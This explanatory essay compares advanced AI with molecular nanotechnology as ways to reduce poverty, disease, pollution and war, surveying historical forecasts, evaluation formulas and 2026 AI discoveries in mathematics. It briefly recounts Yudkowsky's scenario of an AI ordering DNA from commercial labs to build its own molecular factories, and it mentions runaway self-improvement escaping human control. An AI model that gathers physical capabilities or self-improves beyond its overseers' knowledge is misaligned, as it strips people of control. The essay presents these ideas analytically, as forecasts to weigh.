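# Whether advanced AI could solve global problems better than other transformative technologies

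## What is being compared, and where does the claim come from?

Advanced artificial intelligence here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Since about 2000, a number of writers and AI developers have argued that building it would do more against poverty, disease, pollution and war than any other technology could. Their main reason is that such AI could invent the other technologies. They most often compared it with molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building products by putting atoms in chosen positions. Nanotechnology had raised similar hopes in the 1980s, but neither technology existed when the argument about AI began.

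### The technologies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. For example, a single program might run a malaria research project one month and plan a city's water supply the next. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines AGI more strictly, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He suggests training a system with a knowledge cutoff of 1910 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A machine could fail that test and still do most of the daily work of a research institute, which might be enough to reduce disease or pollution. The looser definition is therefore more useful for this comparison.

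Superintelligence is a further step. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as an intellect far better than the ablest people at almost everything, from scientific invention to sound judgement and dealing with others. No example exists. A hypothetical one would be a machine that could out-think the best chemists about chemistry and the best diplomats about a peace treaty. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify, because it was good at chess and nothing else. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, also rules out companies and the scientific community. They achieve things no individual could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and they do many things worse than a single person. (Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

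Specialised AI is built for one kind of task. The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot read a contract or design a solar cell. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. An average protein could in principle take about 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, far too many to check one by one. AlphaFold narrows the search using patterns it learned from roughly 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over several decades. It can now predict the shape of an unfamiliar protein in seconds. According to Hassabis and Manyika, DeepMind ran it on all 200 million proteins known to science within a year and put the results in a free database.

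Molecular nanotechnology would make products by placing atoms or small molecules at chosen positions. The physicist Richard Feynman asked in 1959 what people could build if they could arrange atoms one by one. The Foresight Institute, which promotes the field, traces the idea from his question to the engineer Eric Drexler. The usual example is the nanofactory, a proposed desktop-sized machine that would assemble large objects with atom-by-atom control. In most laboratories, "nanotechnology" has a broader meaning that covers fine powders, coatings and very small electronic parts, so progress in coatings is weak evidence that nanofactories are coming.

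Other technologies belong in the comparison too. Biotechnology, which includes vaccines and engineered crops, already does a good deal to reduce disease and hunger. Clean energy, from solar panels to the fusion reactors still under development, most directly addresses pollution. Human enhancement means raising people's mental abilities, for instance through genetic changes or devices linked to the brain. Smarter people might then come up with the inventions that some hope AI will produce.

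These fields overlap. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a web page on what smarter-than-human AI might be able to build, points out that people may label the same device biotechnology or nanotechnology depending on its scale, how closely it copies living structures, and whether it needs water to work, as a cell's machinery does, or can run in open air. A molecular machine made of designed proteins could count as either, so people can make nanotechnology look stronger by including such machines or more distant by excluding them.

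### Three versions of the claim

The claim is that if people build advanced AI, and it reliably does what they intend, it will remove more of the world's poverty, disease, pollution and war than any other single technology would. It is a large assumption that the AI will reliably do what people intend. AI that does is called "aligned AI", or "Friendly AI" in older texts. Even with that assumption, people have meant different things by the claim.

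The stand-alone claim compares AI with nanotechnology on the assumption that neither helps develop or apply the other. It concerns two hypothetical worlds, one that gets AGI but never a nanofactory, and another that gets nanofactories but has only human minds to design the products and decide who receives them. People who hold the claim expect less misery in the world with AGI. This is the fairest comparison of the two technologies and also the hardest to judge, because it depends on how much thinking can achieve when the means of making things stay roughly as they are.

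The delivery claim holds that AI would do more than nanotechnology because it would deliver nanotechnology, along with new medicines, new sources of energy and whatever else a very capable researcher might invent. This credits AI with everything its inventions achieve, so nanotechnology can at best tie, unless AI is slow to deliver it or unable to. That makes the claim easy to defend but less informative than it sounds. The questions to answer are how much sooner the inventions would come with AI than without it, and how much of each problem would remain afterward.

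The priority claim is that people should now work on AI first. It depends on costs, dates and dangers as well as benefits, so someone can accept it while rejecting one of the other two claims, or the reverse. A person might agree that AI would deliver nanotechnology and still oppose rushing to build AI, because AI built in a hurry might not be aligned. Another might expect nanofactories to do more good than AI and still want AI first, because they fear the weapons nanofactories could make.

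### How the comparison arose

*Engines of creation* (Drexler, 1986), the book that made nanotechnology famous, was partly about AI. Drexler expected advances in artificial intelligence and molecular engineering to lead together to tiny mechanisms controlled by microscopic computers, and he already linked both technologies to wealth and poverty, health and sickness, and peace and war. The Foresight Institute began the same year, inspired by his vision.

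In that vision, AI would do the design work. A product with an immense number of precisely placed parts would be too complicated for unaided engineers, so Drexler looked to automated design systems, which would not need to think like people or act on their own. Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, a post written twenty years after the institute's first conference, says this forecast came true so early that people stopped noticing it. By then, no team could have designed a modern engineered system with pencil and paper. In the 1990s, the post's author had written a program that designed microprocessors from a description of the instructions they should carry out, and colleagues were already calling such programs "design automation" rather than AI. This example supports Drexler only on design, because chip-design software works with components that factories can already make, and nobody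 had the equivalent parts for a nanofactory.

The same post calls nanotechnology versus AI a "perennial question" at Foresight's meetings. People there asked which would come first, and whether the two would develop separately or contribute to each other's progress. The author guessed that real AI was about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade after that.

Ten years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky had seen the order very differently. He was then a young writer on AI, and he later co-founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit devoted to building smarter-than-human AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out a plan for creating a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and improve its own design until it surpassed people. He thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, through war, and he wrote: "To avoid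 losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." His argument is an almost pure form of the priority claim, and it rests mainly on survival rather than on relieving poverty or disease.

Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress, assuming that none of the others came first to speed it up. He gave even odds of nanotechnology by 2010 or earlier, AI by 2020, and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, by 2040. At those rates AI would arrive ten years after nanotechnology. He believed money and effort could speed AI up fairly easily, so he set a target of 2010 for the seed AI and preferred 2005. He thought uploading was too far behind to catch up and stopped considering it. By the end of 2010, neither a nanofactory nor a seed AI of the kind he described existed. Yudkowsky had marked much of the plan as obsolete soon after the Singularity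 Institute started work in July 2000, though mainly because he now thought that a small private team might be enough.

In case nanotechnology came first, Yudkowsky proposed designing in advance a "brute-force" seed AI to run on the extremely fast computers nanotechnology should make possible. Their computing power would make up for the AI's crude design. He also considered attaching tiny devices to neurons to raise a person's intelligence. Since nanotechnology might therefore produce AI or enhanced humans, the fact that AI could invent nanofactories does not by itself make AI the better option. The case for AI then depends on how quickly and safely each technology would lead to the other.

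Bostrom combined these ideas in a 2003 paper. He describes superintelligence as possibly the last invention people would ever need to make, since it would do research better than they could. He lists what it would probably develop, starting with mature molecular manufacturing, which would make possible very powerful computers, the elimination of ageing and disease, and much else. He makes the delivery claim openly when he writes that "a superintelligence equipped with advanced nanotechnology" could eliminate disease, poverty and environmental destruction. He adds the priority claim at the end, on the ground that a superintelligence could protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology.

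Bostrom calls this short paper a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas. In its boldest sentence, he writes that it is hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence could not either solve "or at least help us solve". This claim is weaker than it first appears, because even a good library helps to solve most problems. Bostrom leaves war off his list of evils that superintelligence could eliminate. He mentions it as a threat from nanotechnology, and he suggests that advanced weapons could safely disarm a nuclear power, which is different from giving people fewer reasons to fight.

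Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who founded the SingularityNET Foundation, made the broadest version of the claim in a 2020 *Forbes* interview with the analyst Kathleen Walch. Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* quotes him as saying that any other problem humanity faces can be solved effectively by "first creating a benevolent AGI and then asking the AGI to solve that problem". His examples included curing death and mental illness, saving the environment and travelling to the stars. He also listed building nanotechnology assemblers, so he treated AI's old rival as something AI could build.

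Goertzel's statement depends heavily on the words "benevolent" and "effectively." Calling the AI "benevolent" assumes that people have already made it safe, which may be the hardest part. "Effectively" does not mean soonest or most cheaply, and the difference matters to a patient who needs a drug next year. Goertzel was also seeking money for his own project, which he thought could reach human-level AGI in five to seven years with reasonable funding. He has kept his view of what AI could do since. In *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, an account of a later conversation, he says that a benign superintelligence could bring about pretty much any good outcome people wanted, and that the hard part would be deciding what to want.

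### From a forecast to a business plan

DeepMind has worked on the same idea since Hassabis co-founded it in 2010. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled the two-step plan he took to British investors: "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else". He said the investors were confused, but the founders meant it. Solving intelligence meant building AGI. "Everything else" at first meant the large open questions in science and medicine, and Hassabis now includes productivity and much more.

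Looking back in 2026, he said that the plan had broadly gone "unbelievably well", and he expected AGI within a few years. He was sure that AI would help with climate, energy and disease, but he was more modest about what the plan had delivered so far. The achievement he returned to was AlphaFold, a specialised system, and he said that there ought to be twenty AlphaFolds by now. He also wanted his industry to stop talking about curing cancer and actually cure it. He told his audience that he would have preferred scientists to build AGI slowly in a shared research centre, perhaps ten years later than he now expects it, while specialised systems supplied the benefits. He would therefore have been content for a good part of "everything else" to come before AGI, although he is the best-known proponent of solving intelligence first.

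The general systems have improved quickly even since then. By late 2026 the best of them work as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In the conversation that Hassabis and Manyika published early that year, Hassabis argued that AI was not yet close to AGI because no system could come up with a conjecture as good as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. His objection still stands, because proving a conjecture is different from proposing one. But the systems now do original work at the highest level in at least one science, which is evidence that Yudkowsky and Bostrom did not have when they made their case. Nobody has built a nanofactory, and the case for molecular nanotechnology still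 rests largely on designs and calculations.

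## How can two technologies be compared as ways to solve a problem?

A fair comparison needs a problem, a way to measure it and a date. For example, the problem might be disease, the measure deaths of children under five, and the date 2050. Someone can then estimate how much of the problem each technology would remove by 2050, how much money it would cost and how much damage it would do. Seven criteria go into that estimate, and any one of them can reverse the ranking.

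### The criteria

A technology's chance of arriving depends heavily on the date by which it is needed. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022), Ben Snodin guessed that advanced nanotechnology had a 4–5% chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it is possible at all, an even chance of arriving by around 2110. On these numbers, which he called "very made up", someone who wants to help people alive today would rank nanotechnology much lower than someone planning for the next century.

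The technical share is the part of a problem that new inventions could remove if everyone had them. A perfect malaria vaccine would remove nearly all malaria, while no invention would settle a border dispute by itself. A technology that is unlikely to arrive can still be the better option if its technical share is large enough, but the estimates of its likelihood and its technical share have to describe the same version of the technology. Economist Robin Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* describes five versions of nanotechnology, each adding an assumption to the one before. In the mildest, manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them. In the most radical, small general-purpose factories in or near people's homes can copy themselves in much less than a year. Hanson points out that the radical versions are less likely but would change society more. Combining the mild version's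 chance of arrival with the radical version's technical share would therefore greatly overstate how much nanotechnology can be expected to solve. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI by combining the near-certainty of better programming agents with the powers of a superintelligence.

The adoption share is the fraction of people in need of an invention who get it and use it. It can matter more than the invention itself. *The role of modeling in evaluation of maternal and child health programs* describes a 2003 estimate that high coverage with 23 existing health measures could cut child deaths by more than 60% in the 42 countries where 90% of such deaths occurred.

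Adoption can also fail at several points. *Multisectoral, Combination HIV Prevention for Adolescent Girls and Young Women*, a study of a programme in Zambia, uses a framework with five factors: whether a programme reaches people, whether it works, whether they accept it, whether staff deliver it properly and whether it lasts. If the five factors simply multiplied and each were 80%, only about a third of the possible benefit would remain. A mediocre product that people can use without a clinic could therefore do more good than an excellent one that requires a clinic.

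Speed matters because people suffer while they wait. Suppose one technology removes 20% of a problem from 2035 onward, and another removes 40% from 2050 onward. By 2060, the earlier one will have prevented the equivalent of five full years of the problem (25 years at 20%) and the later one four (10 years at 40%), even though the later one removes twice as much each year.

When money is limited, cost can reverse a ranking of technologies. One that removes a tenth of a problem for $10 billion may be a better purchase than one that removes a quarter of it for $1 trillion. Nobody has a good estimate of what nanotechnology would cost. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a brief review by a large American grant-maker, lists the cost of developing it among the open questions.

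Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that deeper understanding gives people more power both to improve the world and to damage it. If so, a technology with a very large technical share probably also has a large capacity for harm. Making the technology obedient does not solve this, because an aligned superintelligence could do enormous damage on the orders of a dictator or a doomsday cult.

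The last criterion is a technology's effect on other technologies. A modest invention may deserve to rank first because it makes later ones arrive sooner or more safely. In Nielsen's example, an effective missile shield has very different consequences depending on whether it comes before or after many countries have long-range nuclear missiles. This criterion applies to both AI and nanotechnology, since each could speed up the other's development.

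### A simple formula

The first three criteria combine into a rough estimate:

expected share of a problem removed by date T = chance of arrival by T × technical share × adoption share

The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the formula works.

| | Chance of arrival by T | Technical share | Adoption share | Expected share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
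| Nanotechnology | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.035 |

If AI has an 80% chance of removing 30% of the problem, and nanotechnology has a 10% chance of removing 35%, then AI would remove 24% of the problem on average, nearly seven times as much as nanotechnology's 3.5%. The difference comes from the chance of success, since nanotechnology would remove slightly more of the problem if it succeeded.

AI leads in this example only because it is more likely to arrive. Nanotechnology has a higher technical share and the same adoption share, so if it were as likely to arrive as AI, it would lead by 0.28 to 0.24. The two would tie if nanotechnology's chance of arrival were about 69%. Raising its other two estimates would not be enough, because even if nanofactories could remove the entire problem and everyone had one, the result would be only 0.10. AI's adoption share would have to fall from 50% to about 7%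 for the two to tie. People who disagree about this example would therefore do best to discuss when each technology is likely to arrive.

Health planners use a similar formula for real decisions. *Methods used in the Lives Saved Tool (LiST)* (Winfrey, McKinnon and Stover, 2011) describes a computer model that estimates how many child deaths a country could prevent by extending its health services. In one example, the share of children receiving oral rehydration salts, a cheap treatment for diarrhoea, rises from 25% to 50%. The salts are 93% effective against the causes of 95% of diarrhoea deaths, so the model multiplies 0.25 × 0.93 × 0.95 to get about 0.22. It then divides by about 0.77 to account for the deaths that existing coverage already prevents, which gives a 28.8% fall in diarrhoea deaths.

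The same model shows why the benefits of two technologies can't simply be added. If zinc tablets alone would cut diarrhoea deaths by 25%, salts and zinc together would cut them by 46.6%, not by the 53.8% that adding their separate effects gives, because the second treatment can only prevent deaths that the first doesn't. The health model's inputs come from reviews of evidence about existing treatments, but the inputs for AI and nanotechnology are guesses, so the formula is better for finding where people disagree than for deciding who is right.

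The guesses also depend on each other. Most of Snodin's 4–5% for nanotechnology comes from scenarios with "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He multiplied a 16% chance of such AI by 2040, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and a 40% chance that it would follow in time, which gives about 3%. The other 1–2% covers nanotechnology that arrives without transformative AI. Snodin explained in a later comment that even there he mainly had in mind a very powerful AI, just short of transformative, speeding up research.

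AI's progress since 2022 makes the 16% look low. Replacing it with the 80% from the invented example raises the chance of nanotechnology arriving by this route from 3% to 16%. Someone who is optimistic about AI should therefore be more optimistic about nanotechnology too, and can't fill in the two rows of the table independently.

The formula excludes harms because they need a different scale. A 1% fall in malaria does not offset a 1% chance of human extinction, and a single net figure would hide that risk.

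### An attempt to weigh everything

Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, tried to judge nanotechnology's benefits and harms together. They wrote its total value to society, V, as a sum:

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

| Term | Value of nanotechnology for | Their finding |
|---|---|---|
| G | general material wealth | positive, probably modest |
| ε | the environment | positive and very large, mainly through cheap solar power and removal of carbon dioxide from the air |
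| M | military affairs | tentatively positive: a large benefit if precise conventional weapons replace nuclear ones, a large harm if terrorists or rogue states get powerful arsenals |
| Σ | surveillance outside military use | unclear: better detection of dangerous groups, but also a tool of oppression |
| A | artificial intelligence | negative and possibly large, because faster computers could make AI improve too quickly for people to control |
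| S | space travel | positive and large, but less urgent |
| X | everything else, including effects nobody has thought of | unknown |

Umbrello and Baum did not quantify any of the terms, which they considered too complex and ambiguous. They set aside wealth as a smaller factor, space as less urgent and surveillance as too ambiguous. That left two large benefits, environmental protection and nuclear disarmament, to weigh against two large harms, rogue violence and a runaway improvement in AI. They concluded that nanotechnology would probably do more good than harm, mainly because climate change is a well-established danger and the others are more speculative. But they added that it could do more harm than good if rogue violence or runaway AI proved to be a relatively large risk.

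Their verdict depends on what they expected to happen without nanotechnology, and they were inconsistent about this. They marked down the wealth term because the world would probably be richer anyway by the time nanofactories existed, but for climate change they assumed that people would largely fail without nanotechnology. If solar power and carbon removal became cheap by other means first, ε, the term that decides the result, would shrink just as G did. The AI term also depends on timing, because nanotechnology can hasten superintelligence only if superintelligence has not already arrived.

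Umbrello and Baum admit that their sum leaves out connections between the terms. These connections could be large. Tiny, cheap sensors might help governments find terrorists, which would improve M, but also help them watch their critics, which would worsen Σ. A catastrophe in any of the other sectors could make the value of space travel irrelevant. Their paper also assesses only nanotechnology, so a positive V would mean that the world was better off with nanotechnology, but wouldn't show whether AI was better still.

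### Sharing the credit

The biggest connection is that one technology may produce the other. When two technologies work together, measuring each one's contribution by comparing the world with and without it can count some of the benefit twice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI alone would remove 20% of a problem, nanotechnology alone 10%, and the two together 60%, because AI would design products that only nanofactories could make. Without AI, the figure drops from 60% to 10%, so AI's contribution is 50 percentage points. Without nanotechnology, it drops to 20%, so nanotechnology's contribution is 40 points. These contributions add up to 90 points, although the two technologies together remove only 60% of the problem.

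The same method can also give too little credit. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so comparing the world with and without each man gives both zero credit. Two technologies that could each cure the same disease would also get zero credit.

Sempere recommends a method from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, imagines the members of a group joining one at a time in random order, with every order equally likely. Each member's share is the average amount that he or she adds on joining. For two technologies there are only two orders:

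| Order of arrival | AI adds | Nanotechnology adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 20 | 40 |
| Nanotechnology first | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

The credits are 35 for AI and 25 for nanotechnology, which add up to 60. Now suppose that nanotechnology cannot arrive without AI. Nanotechnology alone is then worth nothing, and in the second row AI adds all 60 points. The credits become 40 for AI and 20 for nanotechnology, whereas people who make the delivery claim give AI all 60. Being indispensable raises AI's credit by only five points, because AI without nanofactories would still remove just 20% of the problem.

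A technology's Shapley credit also depends on how many substitutes it has. In one of Shapley's examples, a pair of gloves sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. If one person has a left glove and two people each have a right one, the left glove's owner gets about 67 cents and the others get about 17 cents each. Similarly, AI would get less credit for designing nanofactories if enhanced humans could design them equally well.

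Even the choice of what to count as one technology affects the result. If chips and software count as two separate inventions, both necessary for AI, the method gives each 20 points in the first example. AI's total rises from 35 to 40, although nothing in the world has changed. Sempere found a similar effect when dividing a government into the agencies that deliver a vaccine. *Shapley values an introductory example* says that there is no mathematically "correct" way to assign credit.

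The credits also aren't forecasts, because Shapley's method treats both orders of arrival as equally likely, and few people would now bet on nanofactories coming first. Giving AI a 90% chance of coming first would cut its average contribution to 23 points and raise nanotechnology's to 37, because the technology that arrives second gets the credit for completing the pair. It would be strange to conclude that AI matters less the more likely it is to come first. People would experience the combined effect of 60 points, which is the same however the credit is divided.

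### The value of one more dollar

All these figures measure the total value of a technology, which is the difference between having it and never having it. A government deciding whether to ban a technology needs that figure. A funder with $100 million instead needs to know how much more of the problem its gift would solve, given what everyone else will spend anyway. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing on how to set priorities in research, bases the whole calculation on this comparison between extra investment and no extra investment.

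The value of the next dollar spent on a technology can differ greatly from the technology's total value. Suppose that each doubling of all the money ever spent on a technology adds the same amount to its chance of success. This is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows how hard the problem is, as Cotton-Barratt says of fusion. A gift of $100 million increases total spending by 10% in a field that has had $1 billion, but by only 0.01% in a field that has had $1 trillion. It would therefore add nearly a thousand times as much to the chance of success in the smaller field. Nanotechnology could have one-seventh the total value of the technology it is compared with and still be the better use of the next dollar.

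Nanotechnology is a small field. Snodin guessed in 2022 that $10–100 million a year went to reasonably well-targeted work on it, and AI receives far more. The physicist Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. But a larger field is worth paying for only if the technology it produces would do good and would not have been developed anyway.

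Open Philanthropy was highly uncertain whether faster progress in nanotechnology would be desirable, and it did not know where nanotechnology would add most to what other technologies could do. Snodin leaned against speeding it up, because the effects could be very good or very bad, faster progress might be hard to reverse, and waiting would bring more information. The career-advice group 80,000 Hours says in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* that if automated research eventually delivers nanotechnology, the work people do on it now may turn out to be irrelevant. In that case, an extra dollar spent on nanotechnology today would achieve almost nothing, however valuable nanofactories turned out to be.

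Funders can also choose badly when each considers only the difference made by their own gift. Sempere describes two donors with $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a smaller project that produces 10. The joint project needs both gifts, so each donor credits their own gift with all 15 units and prefers that project, although the two smaller projects would produce 20 units in total. The donors could avoid this mistake by comparing whole plans before giving. Funders of AI and nanotechnology would have the same reason to talk to each other if the two technologies were worth much more together than apart.

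## Why might general intelligence be worth more than any single technology?

People who rank AI above every other technology mostly rely on one argument, which is that a machine better than people at inventing would sooner or later invent whatever the other technologies offer. In steps, it runs:

1. Poverty, disease, pollution and war persist largely because people lack certain inventions or make bad decisions.
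2. Advanced AI would be better than people at both inventing and deciding.
3. So any technology that people could develop against these problems, advanced AI could develop too, and it would also find some that people would miss.
4. Advanced AI would therefore do at least as much against these problems as any other single technology, and probably more.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, made an early version of this argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, explaining its own construction to it, and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. Work on problems such as those of medicine would then "make giant strides every month". He also expected the machines to give useful political and economic advice, which he thought would be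 needed because the end of disease would cause overpopulation and efficient robots would cause unemployment. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

In 2003, Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence might do research better than all people put together. He also argued that if a policy question has a correct answer that reasoning and evidence can reach, a superintelligence should reach it more reliably than people do. Some problems meet that condition much better than others. There is probably a best way to spend a fixed malaria budget, but two peoples who want the same land may not be making a mistake that a superintelligence could correct.

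Yudkowsky gave a reason in 2008 to expect more from AI than today's goals, such as curing cancer, would suggest. He thought the deeper problem was that people cannot program cells. In cancer, cells go on dividing when they should stop, and in one form of diabetes, the body has lost the cells that make insulin. Someone who could write instructions for cells would cure cancer as a special case, along with diabetes and obesity. Solving one general problem can therefore be worth more than solving several specific ones. But "programmable cells" describes a result without giving a method, and Yudkowsky was imagining an aligned AI that already had molecular nanotechnology.

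### Why a machine might out-invent people

An AI could invent more than the best scientists without being cleverer than they are, because copying it could be cheaper than training another scientist. It takes more than twenty years to train a malaria researcher, and just as long to train a second one. Bostrom points out that an extra copy of an AI costs almost nothing apart from the hardware to run it, so a program as good as one researcher could be run as ten thousand copies as soon as enough computers were available.

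*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates how fast a workforce of AI researchers could grow. The computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it could run about ten times as much AI of a given quality as the year before. Together, these trends would allow about 25 times as many AI workers each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. If AI did 1% as much research as people in one year, it would do about a quarter as much the next year and about six times as much the year after. The trends may not last that long, since the largest training runs are likely to reach limits on electricity and other inputs within a decade, according to the paper.

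Speed is a separate advantage. I. J. Good expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons. A mind that ran a million times faster than a person's would do about 19,000 years of human thinking in a week. But a program may need far more steps than a brain to reach the same conclusion, so faster components might not make it think faster.

Many copies of an AI could also work in parallel and share what they learn. I. J. Good noted that machines could exchange information directly, whereas a human committee has to use speech, which is slower. If one copy spent an hour on a method that failed, thousands of others could avoid it. Working in parallel helps most when a job splits into independent parts, and much less when each step depends on the one before.

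AI could also make it easier for ideas to move between fields. A human expert usually masters one or two specialities, so an idea from a distant field may never reach the person who needs it. A single AI system can draw on the methods of many fields at once. AI's most famous result so far depended on this advantage, though it is hard to quantify.

The last mechanism is AI that improves AI. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) begins with a passage from a 1965 paper in which Good described it. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design a better machine, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, though people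 often leave out this condition.

Whether an explosion would follow depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Yudkowsky compares this with a nuclear chain reaction, in which *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. For AI, *k* can stand for how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.5, a first gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. If *k* is 0.9, the total approaches 10. If *k* stays above 1, the gains keep growing until some resource runs out.

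Yudkowsky also describes a case in which a machine's self-improvement stalls almost at once. Suppose the gain equals the base-10 logarithm of the work put in. A thousand units of work then produce a gain of 3. Adding those 3 units to the original thousand raises the gain only to about 3.0013, so the machine's ability to improve itself would make little difference.

Even with a favourable *k*, the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, and without that delay the same *k* would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. An AI that improved by rewriting its own software might similarly advance much faster than one that had to wait for a new chip factory.

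In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues expected AI to improve quickly, partly because spare computers might already be available when someone wrote the right software. They also acknowledged that improvements would get harder after the easiest ones had been made. Nobody has measured *k* for AI research as a whole.

### When the argument works

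Even if all these mechanisms work, AI is sure to match rival technologies only if, among other conditions, it arrives no later than they do. The possibility that it would arrive later was a serious worry in 2003, but it is a much smaller one now, after AI's progress in 2026.

The argument for AI also depends on the AI being aligned, because an unaligned superintelligence could leave people much worse off than if they had never built one. Bostrom describes two ways alignment could fail. The builders might design a superintelligence to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team might make a mistake in specifying its goals.

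Someone also has to use the AI on these problems, and its owners might prefer to sell advertising. The same is true of nanofactories, whose owners could make luxury goods or weapons. So this is more a reason to expect less from both technologies than a reason to favor one over the other.

Finally, greater intelligence helps only if the missing ingredient is an invention or a decision. Oral rehydration salts already prevent most deaths from diarrhoea in the children who get them, and a better formula would not help the children who don't. The invention also has to be possible. An associate editor of the book in which Good published his 1962 essay added a note saying that even a very good AI might fail to solve some problems for a long time. The editor's example was psychical research, where the best scientists had made no decisive progress in decades. They probably made none because there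 was nothing to find, which no amount of intelligence would change.

Bostrom's forecast of an end to disease, poverty and environmental destruction assumed a superintelligence that had advanced nanotechnology. Judging AI by that forecast means comparing AI plus nanotechnology with nanotechnology alone, and adding almost anything useful to nanotechnology would be an improvement. A fair comparison of the two technologies requires knowing what a superintelligence could do with the laboratories and factories that people already have, which Bostrom's short paper does not answer.

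A good argument for AI is that it doesn't depend on any single technology. In Yudkowsky's 2008 account, nanotechnology is only the most promising of several ways a superintelligence might gain the power to build things quickly, and if one failed, it would look for another. Suppose nanofactories are impossible for some reason chemists haven't yet discovered. Decades of work on them would then produce very little, while an AI could turn to vaccines, crops or solar cells. Snodin gives advanced nanotechnology a 50% chance of being possible, so there could be a 50% chance that this flexibility matters.

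They can add that nanofactories would not do most of the thinking that solving a problem requires. Even with a machine that could make any molecule, someone would still have to work out which molecule stops Alzheimer's disease. Yudkowsky expected an aligned AI with nanotechnology to solve any problem that can be solved by either moving atoms or creative thought, and nanofactories supply only the ability to move atoms.

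The reply makes a strong case that AI is more versatile than nanotechnology, but it addresses less fully how much of each problem AI would remove, or how quickly. One of Yudkowsky's own scenarios, from 2013, shows how easily a forecast can skip over the slow parts. An AI works out how to predict the shapes of proteins and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which advertised delivery in 72 hours. It uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories, and soon has nanotechnology. AlphaFold, a specialised program, has since learned to predict protein shapes, a step that once seemed to need a superintelligence, but no molecular factories have followed. This does not refute the scenario, because the machine it describes is far more capable and designing a working device is harder than predicting the shape of a natural protein.

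### What AI had invented by late 2026

Good and Bostrom were writing about machines that did not exist. In 2026, AI began to produce major discoveries, mostly in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes how quickly this happened. In May, an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. In October, it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic.

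The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If they do, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. For example, there are about 2 quintillion primes below 10<sup>20</sup>, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for counting them is off by less than one part in 100 million. Mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades and published thousands of results that assumed it, but nobody had proved it.

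Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* how the proof came about. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a similar statement about certain curves using Stepanov's method, which relies on polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. The method did not carry over to ordinary whole numbers because nobody knew what "many times over" should mean for them. The decisive idea was to imitate the method with a long chain of "theta lifts", a tool from another part of number theory that carries functions from one group of symmetries to another. Alpöge credits that idea to Claude. The work took from 6 October to 16 November.

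This is a striking case of transfer between fields. Williams reports that in March the mathematician Terence Tao said people prize such problems because solving them probably requires a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Tao later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Claude also contributed more than a search engine or calculator would have. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

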